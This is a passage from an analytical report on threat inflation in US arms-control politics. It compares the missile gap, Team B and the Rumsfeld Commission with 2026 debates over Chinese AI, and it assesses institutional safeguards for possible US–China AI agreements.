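According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican congressman Curt Weldon complained that the Gates panel had never heard from the members of Congress who alleged political influence. The Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment* suggested that the Clinton administration had framed the question to get a reassuring answer. The panel gives a less sinister account, in which the Pentagon's own missile defence office and Space Command requested the estimate, and the estimate's scope shrank during drafting.

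In September 1996, before the Gates panel reported, Congress passed a law creating a second group, the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States. Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defence, chaired it. Republican leaders in Congress nominated six of its nine members and Democratic leaders three. All nine signed its *Executive Summary* (1998) on 15 July. They concluded that North Korea or Iran could have a missile able to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to build one, and Iraq within ten. They warned that for several of those years the United States might not know that a country had made the decision.

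On 31 August, less than seven weeks later, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket. The rocket failed to put its small satellite into orbit, but its third stage surprised American intelligence and made the commission look prescient.

The agencies' next full estimate, in 1999, was more alarming. Thielmann points out in *Rumsfeld Reprise?* that it also changed the definition of a threat. The agencies had previously counted a missile from the date it was ready for use, but now they counted it from its first flight test. If a country needed five years to get from a test to a working weapon, the new definition alone would move the forecast date of the threat five years earlier. The estimate also gave more prominence to what countries "could" do than to what they were likely to do.

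Missile defence advocates now had a stronger argument against the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Russia had made another agreement, START II, conditional on the treaty, so the two governments also lost a verified cut of about half in their long-range nuclear weapons.

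The commission did not recommend any of this. One of its members, the physicist Richard Garwin, insists in *What we did* (1998) that it judged only the threat and took no position on the response. He opposed the planned defence because an attacker could defeat it cheaply, for instance by hiding a warhead inside a large balloon. Many Republicans had wanted missile defences before the commission met, and Bush might have left the treaty even without its report. But the report and the North Korean launch made leaving easier to justify.

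### Judging a forecast afterwards

By July 2003 none of the three countries had tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one, and Thielmann called the commission "spectacularly wrong". He had recently retired from the State Department's intelligence bureau, the only agency to dissent publicly from the gloomier estimates, so he was not a neutral judge. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, 19 years after the report.

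Neither date shows whether the commission inflated the threat, because its five years began with a decision that outsiders might be unable to date. A supporter could count back five years from the 2017 test and call the forecast correct, while a critic could assume that North Korea had decided by 1998 and call it wrong.

A forecast is inflated if it claims more than the evidence supported at the time, so its outcome alone doesn't show whether it was inflated. Suppose ten events each have a 10 per cent chance on the available evidence, and an official announces all ten as certain. All ten announcements are inflated, even though on average one of the events will happen and the official will seem to have been right about it.

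It is fair to judge the commission's five-year figure by what people could have known in 1998. The commission had three years of evidence that came after the 1995 estimate. It knew that North Korea had apparently tested its medium-range No Dong missile only once before deploying and selling it, and that countries were sharing missile technology. But richer countries had taken far longer than five years to build intercontinental missiles. Five years was therefore defensible as a guess at how quickly a determined country with foreign help might build one, and Garwin says the figure meant only that.

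But the commission also wrote that North Korea and Iran each gave high priority to threatening American territory, which suggested that the five years had already begun. Newspaper columnists went further. William Safire of *The New York Times* wrote that the country no longer had "the luxury of several years" to put up a defence. Some of the commentary clearly inflated the threat, and the report is a borderline case.

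The 1995 forecast proved correct, since no such missile had appeared by 2010. The auditors were still right that the agencies had claimed too much certainty.

### The cases compared

The table shows which signs appeared in each historical case.

| Sign | Missile gap | SALT II and Team B | Rumsfeld Commission | New START | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public claims far above official measurements | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
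| Revisions that only go up | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Outside panels chosen for one view | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Disclosures timed to campaigns | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incumbents copying challengers | No | Yes | Partly | No | Only among candidates |
| Words for cooperation becoming unusable | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Estimates from people who profit from them | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No | No |
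| What happened to the agreement | Senate approved the 1963 test ban | No Senate vote | US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 | Approved, expired in 2026 | US left in 2018 |

The signs can show that an estimate deserves a second look, but the number of signs does not predict what happens to an agreement. The test ban followed a scare that had several of them. The Iran deal collapsed with almost none, because its opponents mostly attacked its terms and did not need to exaggerate Iran's strength.

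### Checking the numbers

Analysts can find claims far above official measurements by comparing a politician's or commentator's figure with the latest official one for the same date and in the same units. Joseph Alsop's forecast of 1,000 Soviet missiles in 1961 stands out in such a comparison. A large gap can also mean that the speaker has newer evidence or that the official figure is too low, as American estimates of Soviet missiles were in the 1960s.

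Upward revisions are harder to interpret, because estimates of a growing arsenal rise even when nobody exaggerates. Comparing successive forecasts for the same future year avoids this problem. If new evidence were as likely to lower a forecast as to raise it, four increases in a row would happen by chance only one time in 16. Forecasts of Soviet missiles fell as the 1960 election approached, so the missile gap does not show this pattern of repeated increases. A reader should also check whether the definition of what is being forecast has changed, as it did in 1999.

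A run of increases in threat estimates can be an honest response to a rival's actions. An intelligence official told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agencies updated their annual missile report immediately after North Korea's 1998 launch because they felt the news could not wait for the next full estimate.

### Checking the sources

An outside panel's credibility depends partly on who chose its members and what question they were asked. Team B was one-sided in both respects. The Rumsfeld Commission had a Republican majority but was asked a neutral question. Its members could add dissenting footnotes, and none did, although Garwin and others disagreed with Rumsfeld about missile defence. Its conclusion is therefore more credible than Team B's. Even a one-sided panel can have a legitimate purpose. The Gates panel, which defended the 1995 estimate, recommended a permanent "Red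 Team" to look for ways a threat might arrive sooner.

Estimates from people who profit from them take more work to trace, since a figure may pass through several speeches and newspapers before it reaches the public. Stuart Symington's claims about Soviet missile tests came from a man who worked for an American missile maker. But people who build a technology often understand it best, so a commercial interest is a reason to check an estimate against another source, not to ignore it.

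### Checking the politics

A disclosure looks suspicious when officials have had the information for a long time and it comes out just before a vote. Frank Church's announcement about Soviet troops in Cuba fits this pattern. The Rumsfeld Commission also reported in an election year, but it took the full six months that the law allowed from its first meeting. Candidates sometimes choose not to disclose what they know. In 1944 Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, knew that the United States had been reading Japanese codes before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Manpearl describes how the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, sent an officer to ask Dewey to keep the secret because the codes were still in use, and Dewey never used it in the campaign.

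One sign that an incumbent is copying a challenger is a change of position that follows a political attack or a lost primary, with no new intelligence in between. Gerald Ford's retreat from détente fits this pattern well. Bill Clinton is a harder case. In 1996 his administration made national missile defence a formal procurement programme, which Thielmann attributes to a belief that Congress would not otherwise approve further cuts in nuclear weapons. That looks more like bargaining with Congress than copying a challenger.

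Language is the easiest sign to check, because anyone can search speeches for a word. It is a warning when politicians stop naming a policy they still support, as Ford did. But words also fall out of use for harmless reasons, such as a leader preferring a new one.

### American AI politics in December 2026

The best recent test is a report on Chinese open-weight models that two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published on 20 November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. Its main evidence is an American AI developer's finding that a model from Z.ai could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model from five months earlier.

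By the report's own evidence, the lag in this skill had shrunk from six months to five. Independent measurements are close to that. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking at 6–10 months for most of 2025 and 4–7 months in July 2026. Its latest results, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest the gap has broadly held since. Barry's estimate for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of the July range. The House report makes a small change sound like a collapse, but its underlying figure is reasonable.

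The seven signs read as follows.

| Sign | Reading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claims far above official measurements | Unclear | The House report is close to the tests on hacking, but no official measurement exists for claims about Beijing's intentions |
| Revisions that only go up | Absent | Late-November reporting said Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind |
| Outside panels chosen for one view | Unclear | Two Republican chairmen led the House inquiry, but it was not an outside panel |
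| Disclosures timed to campaigns | Unclear | Security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying in September, but the House report came 17 days after the election |
| Incumbents copying challengers | Unclear | The administration tightened chip limits in November, as Democrats had demanded, but during the Nvidia scandal |
| Words for cooperation becoming unusable | Absent | Seventeen senators openly asked for a "formal agreement" with China |
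| Estimates from people who profit from them | Present | The House report's main claim about hacking rests on an AI developer's finding |

Estimates of China's technology gap have moved in both directions. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said Chinese companies were under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying.

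The timing of the House report is ambiguous in another way. It appeared the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so it may have been intended to influence the mood around the talks. But the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) dates the start of the inquiry to April, before any of the year's three summits.

The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* says that two senior House Republicans warned of China's "growing dominance" when they asked Trump to support cheap American models. The warning has some basis in that context, because Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. But it would badly overstate China's position in AI in general. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per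 cent to China.

The word "pause" is now politically riskier than "agreement". Trump has attacked the warnings behind proposals for a pause, yet the same 17 senators asked him to consider one. He and Xi also agreed to set up a channel on AI, which the headline of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes as being about safety. In 1976 President Ford stopped using the word "détente" for his own policy, but nothing comparable has happened to cooperation on AI.

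The one warning sign that is clearly present has an innocent explanation, since AI developers have the skills to run such tests. But they also sell models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and the House report recommends building an American alternative. Government testing is a partial check on them. CAISI has a mandate to evaluate Chinese models, but it also exists to advance American leadership in AI, so it is not disinterested either. Its spring estimate of how far China lags was one of the longest any group published in 2026, so if its mission biases it, the bias does not seem to be towards exaggerating China's progress.

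On this evidence, outbidding had not seriously distorted American estimates of Chinese AI by December 2026. But four of the seven readings are unclear, so that judgement could change quickly.

### The cost of each mistake

Much of the House report's warning is sound, so dismissing it because of who supplied the evidence would be dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, an open-weight Chinese model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The House report also cites public accounts of break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The tool's origin does not show that Beijing was involved, but the break-ins were a problem for the banks whether or not it was.

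Believing a false warning can be just as harmful. In the autumn of 1919, critics accused the attorney general, A. Mitchell Palmer, of acting too slowly against radicals. The following spring, while running for president, he warned that radicals would launch a revolution on 1 May. Troops moved into many cities, but nothing happened. Manpearl recounts that newspapers that had praised Palmer now ridiculed him for "crying wolf". Anarchists had set off bombs in several cities less than a year before, including one at Palmer's own house, so his false alarm made a real danger easier to dismiss.

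The right amount of doubt depends on what a government plans to do about the warning. Using invented numbers, suppose that ignoring a true warning does 10 points of harm. If the response is to fix software faster, acting on a false warning might do only 1 point of harm, so acting is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being true. If the response is to abandon a useful agreement, acting on a false warning might do 10 points of harm, and the chance would have to be above one half. A senator could therefore believe the House report enough to vote for better cyber defences without treating it as a reason to reject talks with China.

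Readers of the Rumsfeld Commission's report often skipped this step. North Korea's missile programme was real, and by the time of the 2017 test the United States had interceptors in Alaska and California that might have stopped a small attack. But pursuing these defences also led to the end of two arms agreements with Russia, which already had thousands of warheads.

### What would change the reading

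New measurements matter most. If Chinese models fall nine months behind and politicians still say the gap is closing, the first sign will clearly be present. If a Chinese model beats the best American ones on private tests, the hawks' warnings about model quality will have become accurate.

Changes in how the government measures China's progress deserve as much attention as the results. CAISI might stop publishing its evaluations, or start reporting what Chinese companies could build instead of what their models can do. Either would resemble the 1999 change of definition. There could be a good reason, such as China deciding to stop releasing its best models, but any new figures would no longer be comparable with the old ones.

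The Congress that meets in January 2027 may set up an inquiry into Chinese AI. If one party chooses most of the members and they examine only how the threat might be worse than it seems, the inquiry will look like Team B. If members from both parties can publish dissents and nobody does, its conclusions will deserve more weight, even if they are alarming.

The 2028 presidential primaries will be a chance to check for the political warning signs. Some of the senators who asked for an agreement in September 2026 may run or have to defend their seats. If they stop using the word "agreement" after a rival attacks them, and no new evidence about China has emerged in the meantime, outbidding will be the likeliest explanation. It won't be the likeliest explanation if they change their minds after inspectors or intelligence agencies catch China breaking a promise.

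## Institutions and designs that protect agreements

A buffer is an institution, procedure or design choice that makes a threat estimate or an agreement less vulnerable to outbidding. Some buffers help people check what a politician says about a rival country. Others help an agreement win votes or make it harder for the next president to abandon. Most have drawbacks, and some that worked for missiles may not suit AI.

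### Checking the estimates

American intelligence agencies can record a dissent when they disagree with a joint estimate. This is easy to do, but dissents have rarely calmed a public debate. The Army and Navy's low forecast of Soviet missiles in 1960, for example, didn't reach the analysts at RAND. A dissent about Chinese AI would help only if the agencies published it beside the joint estimate.

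Governments could also score forecasts afterwards. One common method, the Brier score, takes the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it, so lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst sees a 90 per cent chance that a Chinese model will lead on a private test within a year, and another sees a 30 per cent chance. If no Chinese model leads, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.09. One result could be luck, so judging an analyst fairly takes dozens of forecasts. Missile forecasts often looked 5 to 15 years ahead, which made this impractical. AI companies release new models every few months, so analysts could build a record much faster. Scoring can't settle arguments about Beijing's intentions, though, because no test measures them.

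Published measurements are the most direct check on a politician's figures. The main official source of these measurements in the United States was CAISI, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no power over model releases, and Asia Society notes that companies let it test their models voluntarily.

CAISSI lost much of its independence in 2026. In April the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations while they carried out an executive order on AI. In August Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department to ask why (Khanna (2026)). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent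 head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration also planned to move three senior officials there.

Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more than the $10 million a year it gets now, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. But a president who wants to exaggerate or play down China's progress can now influence both the testers and what the public learns from them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government is also withholding key documents about the framework, which it had agreed in September to release. Jay Clayton, the director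 of national intelligence, oversees estimates of foreign AI and also leads the president's AI task force (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). No evidence has emerged that he has changed an estimate to suit a policy.

Some measurements are still being published. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a new chemistry test from Scale AI, a company that also sells AI to the armed forces. Britain's AI Security Institute still tests Chinese models. An American president can't easily silence it, though American hawks may find it easier to ignore than an American institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now produce most safety assessments themselves or choose who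 does.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research on what AI can do and how it could cause harm. Its experts don't test models or recommend policies. China was among the countries that nominated advisers for the first edition in 2025, so the report is hard to dismiss as one government's view. But it isn't meant to measure how far behind China is, so it could do little to correct an exaggerated claim about the race.

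### Bringing senators in early

In the decade before 1985, three arms agreements with the Soviet Union, including SALT II, failed to win enough support in the Senate. Most senators had learned the details only after the negotiators finished. The Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, Bob Dole and Robert Byrd, responded by creating the Arms Control Observer Group, with President Ronald Reagan's support. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group* describes how the group's 12 members could join American delegations, question the negotiators in private and meet Soviet officials informally. Senators could therefore raise objections while there was still time to act on them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks the group slowly built support for arms control instead of organising support that already existed.

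Its first big success was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev on medium-range missiles. The Senate rejected a final set of amendments and approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Malcolm Wallop, an original member of the group, was among the five who voted no, although the Federation of American Scientists says that every original member voted yes.

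The treaty had other advantages that could explain so large a majority. Reagan was a hawk, and his staff called it "Ronald Reagan's treaty" to win support, as Frank Jones recounts in War Room, a journal of the US Army War College. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, William Crowe, called it "militarily sufficient and adequately verifiable", which undermined the conservatives' case against it (Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle*). The approaching election also helped. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), Republicans wanted a treaty to show that military strength had brought peace, and Democrats wanted one too. By contrast, the 1980 election year made SALT II harder to save. An election seems to help an agreement when both parties want credit for it, so avoiding election years is not always wise.

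The Observer Group's successor did less to help New START. Only two senators travelled to watch the talks. Jon Kyl, the leading Republican on the treaty, used the group's meetings to look for weaknesses in it. According to one account, "there wasn't a getting to yes option." Senate staff then opened the meetings to everyone on the two main committees and made sure a senior Democrat was there to answer questions. Carl Levin, who sometimes chaired the meetings, thought they helped because the administration could deal with concerns early. But only four of the 13 Republicans who voted for the treaty belonged to the group.

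Early involvement therefore works best when members are willing to be persuaded. An AI group would need Republicans, but none signed the September 2026 letters asking for diplomacy with China. It should probably also include House members, because a limit on AI companies might require a law. The main drawbacks are that members may leak information and that early access helps determined opponents.

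### What inspectors would have to show

Verification protects an agreement by helping its supporters answer the charge that they are simply trusting the rival. Crowe's statement helped the INF Treaty's supporters in this way. The Iran deal also had thorough inspections, but they couldn't save it from critics who mainly objected to its terms.

AI inspectors would have a harder job than missile inspectors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could prove to rivals that its AI would not threaten their survival. It would have to show that its known systems posed no such threat and that it had no secret ones. Proving that it had no secret systems might require tracking much of the country's computing power. A limit on AI development would raise the same problem for both governments, and American companies would worry about revealing trade secrets.

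### Buying the last nine votes

Supporters can also offer hawks something in return, as Kennedy did with his test-ban safeguards and Obama with money for nuclear weapons. Jones adds that Sam Nunn and senators from both parties used their votes on SALT II to bargain for higher defence spending.

In a hypothetical example, the United States and China have agreed to limit very large training runs. All 100 senators will vote, so the treaty needs 67 votes, and it starts with 58.

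| Measure added | Senators gained | Senators lost | Total in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58 |
| A promise to keep chip controls on China | 4 | 0 | 62 |
| More money for intelligence on Chinese data centres | 3 | 0 | 65 |
| An exemption for military AI, with money to use it | 5 | 3 | 67 |

The first two measures do not change the limit, though the promise on chips removes something that negotiators could have offered Beijing. The exemption does much more damage. Suppose the two countries would carry out 20 very large runs a year without the treaty and 8 with it. The exemption lets the American armed forces carry out 3 more, and China insists on the same right. The total rises to 14, so winning the last two votes has halved the number of runs the treaty prevents, from 12 to 6.

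The president might do better to look for those two votes elsewhere, for example by asking a respected hawk to endorse the treaty. Funding cyber defence would also leave the limit unchanged, but it might attract fewer senators. If three opponents missed the vote, the treaty would need only 65 votes, as New START did.

### Quiet channels

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and some crews aimed their guns at the other side. An American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, crews had to keep clear of the other side's ships, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks. The two navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to discuss them.

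The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement took effect without a Senate vote. It didn't limit the size of either fleet, so hawks had little to attack. Naval officers ran it, and both sides wanted to keep their sailors alive. It stayed in force after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when SALT II no longer had a chance of ratification. John Warner, who had signed the agreement as secretary of the navy, later joined the Senate Arms Control Observer Group.

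The AI incident channel announced in September 2026 could work similarly, but a government could hide an accident inside an AI laboratory, whereas both crews can see a collision at sea. And most advanced AI belongs to companies, which are outside the military chain of command. China has also been less willing than the Soviet Union to protect such contacts from politics. It suspended similar maritime talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

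The May 2024 AI talks in Geneva show how much the choice of delegates matters. Brookings says that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society thinks both delegations lacked people with technical knowledge and authority over advanced models, and that this was the main reason the channel did not survive the change of president. On either account, a quiet channel needs specialists on both sides who can keep meeting after an election.

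### Safety without a bargain

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel" for now, instead of a binding agreement. Each country would make its own AI safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. The governments would share warnings about new threats and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control.

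Sheehan would judge each exchange by whether it helps safety much more than capability. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. If a technical exchange seemed too risky, officials could instead discuss their general approach to testing. American officials could also learn from China's experience of registering and testing models, though Sheehan doesn't want them to copy its controls on speech.

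The method doesn't depend on trust. If Chinese officials said they took a danger seriously, the Americans would have no reason to believe them, but they could ask detailed questions that would soon reveal whether the officials had thought about it. Sheehan also rules out trading safety for chips, because a government that treats safety as a concession would work on it half-heartedly.

Brookings supports much the same approach and suggests starting with cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. It would keep export controls and China's open models off the agenda. It considers the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons a useful model because neither president made his own policy depend on the other's, and they negotiated only the timing and manner of the announcement.

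This arrangement is hard for hawks to outbid because a president who promises China nothing can't easily be accused of giving anything away, and there is no treaty for a successor to withdraw from. Some China hawks could accept it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter chip controls, says such controls would not prevent cooperation on AI safety, although he also wants the talks to aim for some limits.

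Dodge and Hochberg would still object to sharing. They point to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's plan to spread civilian nuclear technology, which sometimes helped weapons programmes. Sheehan's test is meant to prevent this, but it works only if someone correctly judges how a method could be misused.

The bigger weakness is that the approach restrains nobody. If each government thinks it must race because the other is racing, learning about the other's safety tests may not change its mind. Sheehan accepts that the approach might not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

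### Ending an agreement

Treaty status did not stop Trump's first administration from leaving the INF Treaty or the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023). Voters may not object to such withdrawals. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it.

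The exit clause may therefore matter as much as the legal form. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit clauses in earlier agreements and proposes one for a cap on the computing power used to train AI.

| Agreement | How long it was to last | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years or so | 2 years | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
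| START, 1991 | 15 years, with extensions of 5 | 6 months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with one extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Expired in 2026 |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and left again |
| Finke's AI proposal | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | 4 months | – |

During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, such as progress in preventing misuse or loss of control. If the governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. A country could leave early only in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre has taken about that long, and a country outside the agreement could otherwise catch up before the members were free to respond.

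A short notice period makes the agreement easier for hawks to accept, but also easier to abandon. A president who took office on 20 January could withdraw the country by 20 May. With two years' notice, the country would still be bound at the midterm elections, when voters could react. But it might also be bound to a partner that was cheating.

The end date also needs to be chosen carefully. A five-year agreement signed in 2027 would expire in 2032, during a presidential campaign. Finke also warns that companies expecting the cap to end might spend its last months preparing to race, and that lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. A fixed term would still reassure senators who feared giving up American freedom permanently. Expiry dates drove hawks away from the Iran deal, but that was because its main limits applied only to Iran.

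### How strong the evidence is

This ranking concerns how well the evidence shows that each buffer works, not how useful it would be if it did.

| Rank | Buffer | Best evidence | Main doubt for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paired security measures | The Joint Chiefs in 1963 and senators in 2010 said what they wanted in return for support | Concessions may undo the limit |
| 2 | A hawkish sponsor | Survey experiments and the INF vote | Few hawks want a limit |
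| 3 | Quiet technical channels | The Incidents at Sea Agreement outlasted several crises | China has suspended similar talks |
| 4 | Verification | Military support for the INF Treaty | Secret projects are hard to rule out |
| 5 | Early involvement of legislators | Large majorities in 1988 and 1992, but a mixed record in 2010 | Needs members who are open to an agreement |
| 6 | Exit clauses and legal form | Presidents have left treaties as well as lighter agreements | AI may change too fast for a long notice period |
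| 7 | Timing around elections | The INF Treaty passed in an election year, but SALT II stalled in one | Depends on what both parties want |
| 8 | Protected estimates | Accurate dissents had little effect in 1960 | The American testing centre has stopped publishing |
| 9 | AI safety in parallel | No record yet | Leaves both countries free to race |

Protected estimates rank low partly because governments have seldom tried to publish measurements of a rival during a debate. They also require little sacrifice, so they may be worth trying on weaker evidence than would justify a concession that halves a treaty's benefit.

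### Whether buffers protect bad agreements

Some of these buffers could help a president avoid criticism that an agreement deserves. Quiet channels keep officials out of public view, and lighter legal forms avoid a difficult vote. A president can also wait until after an election, when defeated senators no longer have to answer to voters. If Dodge and Hochberg are right that China would cheat on an AI agreement while the United States complied, these buffers would shield a bad agreement from its opponents.

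Several buffers that protect agreements also make it easier to expose a bad one. A published measurement might show that China is further ahead than supporters claim, and inspectors might catch China cheating. Kyl's hostile questions gave the administration a chance to find real faults in New START before the vote. The Senate's two-thirds rule already gives opponents unusual power, since senators representing a minority of Americans can block a treaty.

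That reply doesn't apply to buffers that work by hiding an agreement or avoiding a vote on it. Secrecy is easier to defend for an incident hotline, which costs little and which a president can close at any time. A binding limit on AI would affect the whole economy, so its supporters would have a weak case for keeping it from Congress. If they kept it from Congress anyway, they would also lose the congressional approval that might make a later president hesitate to withdraw.
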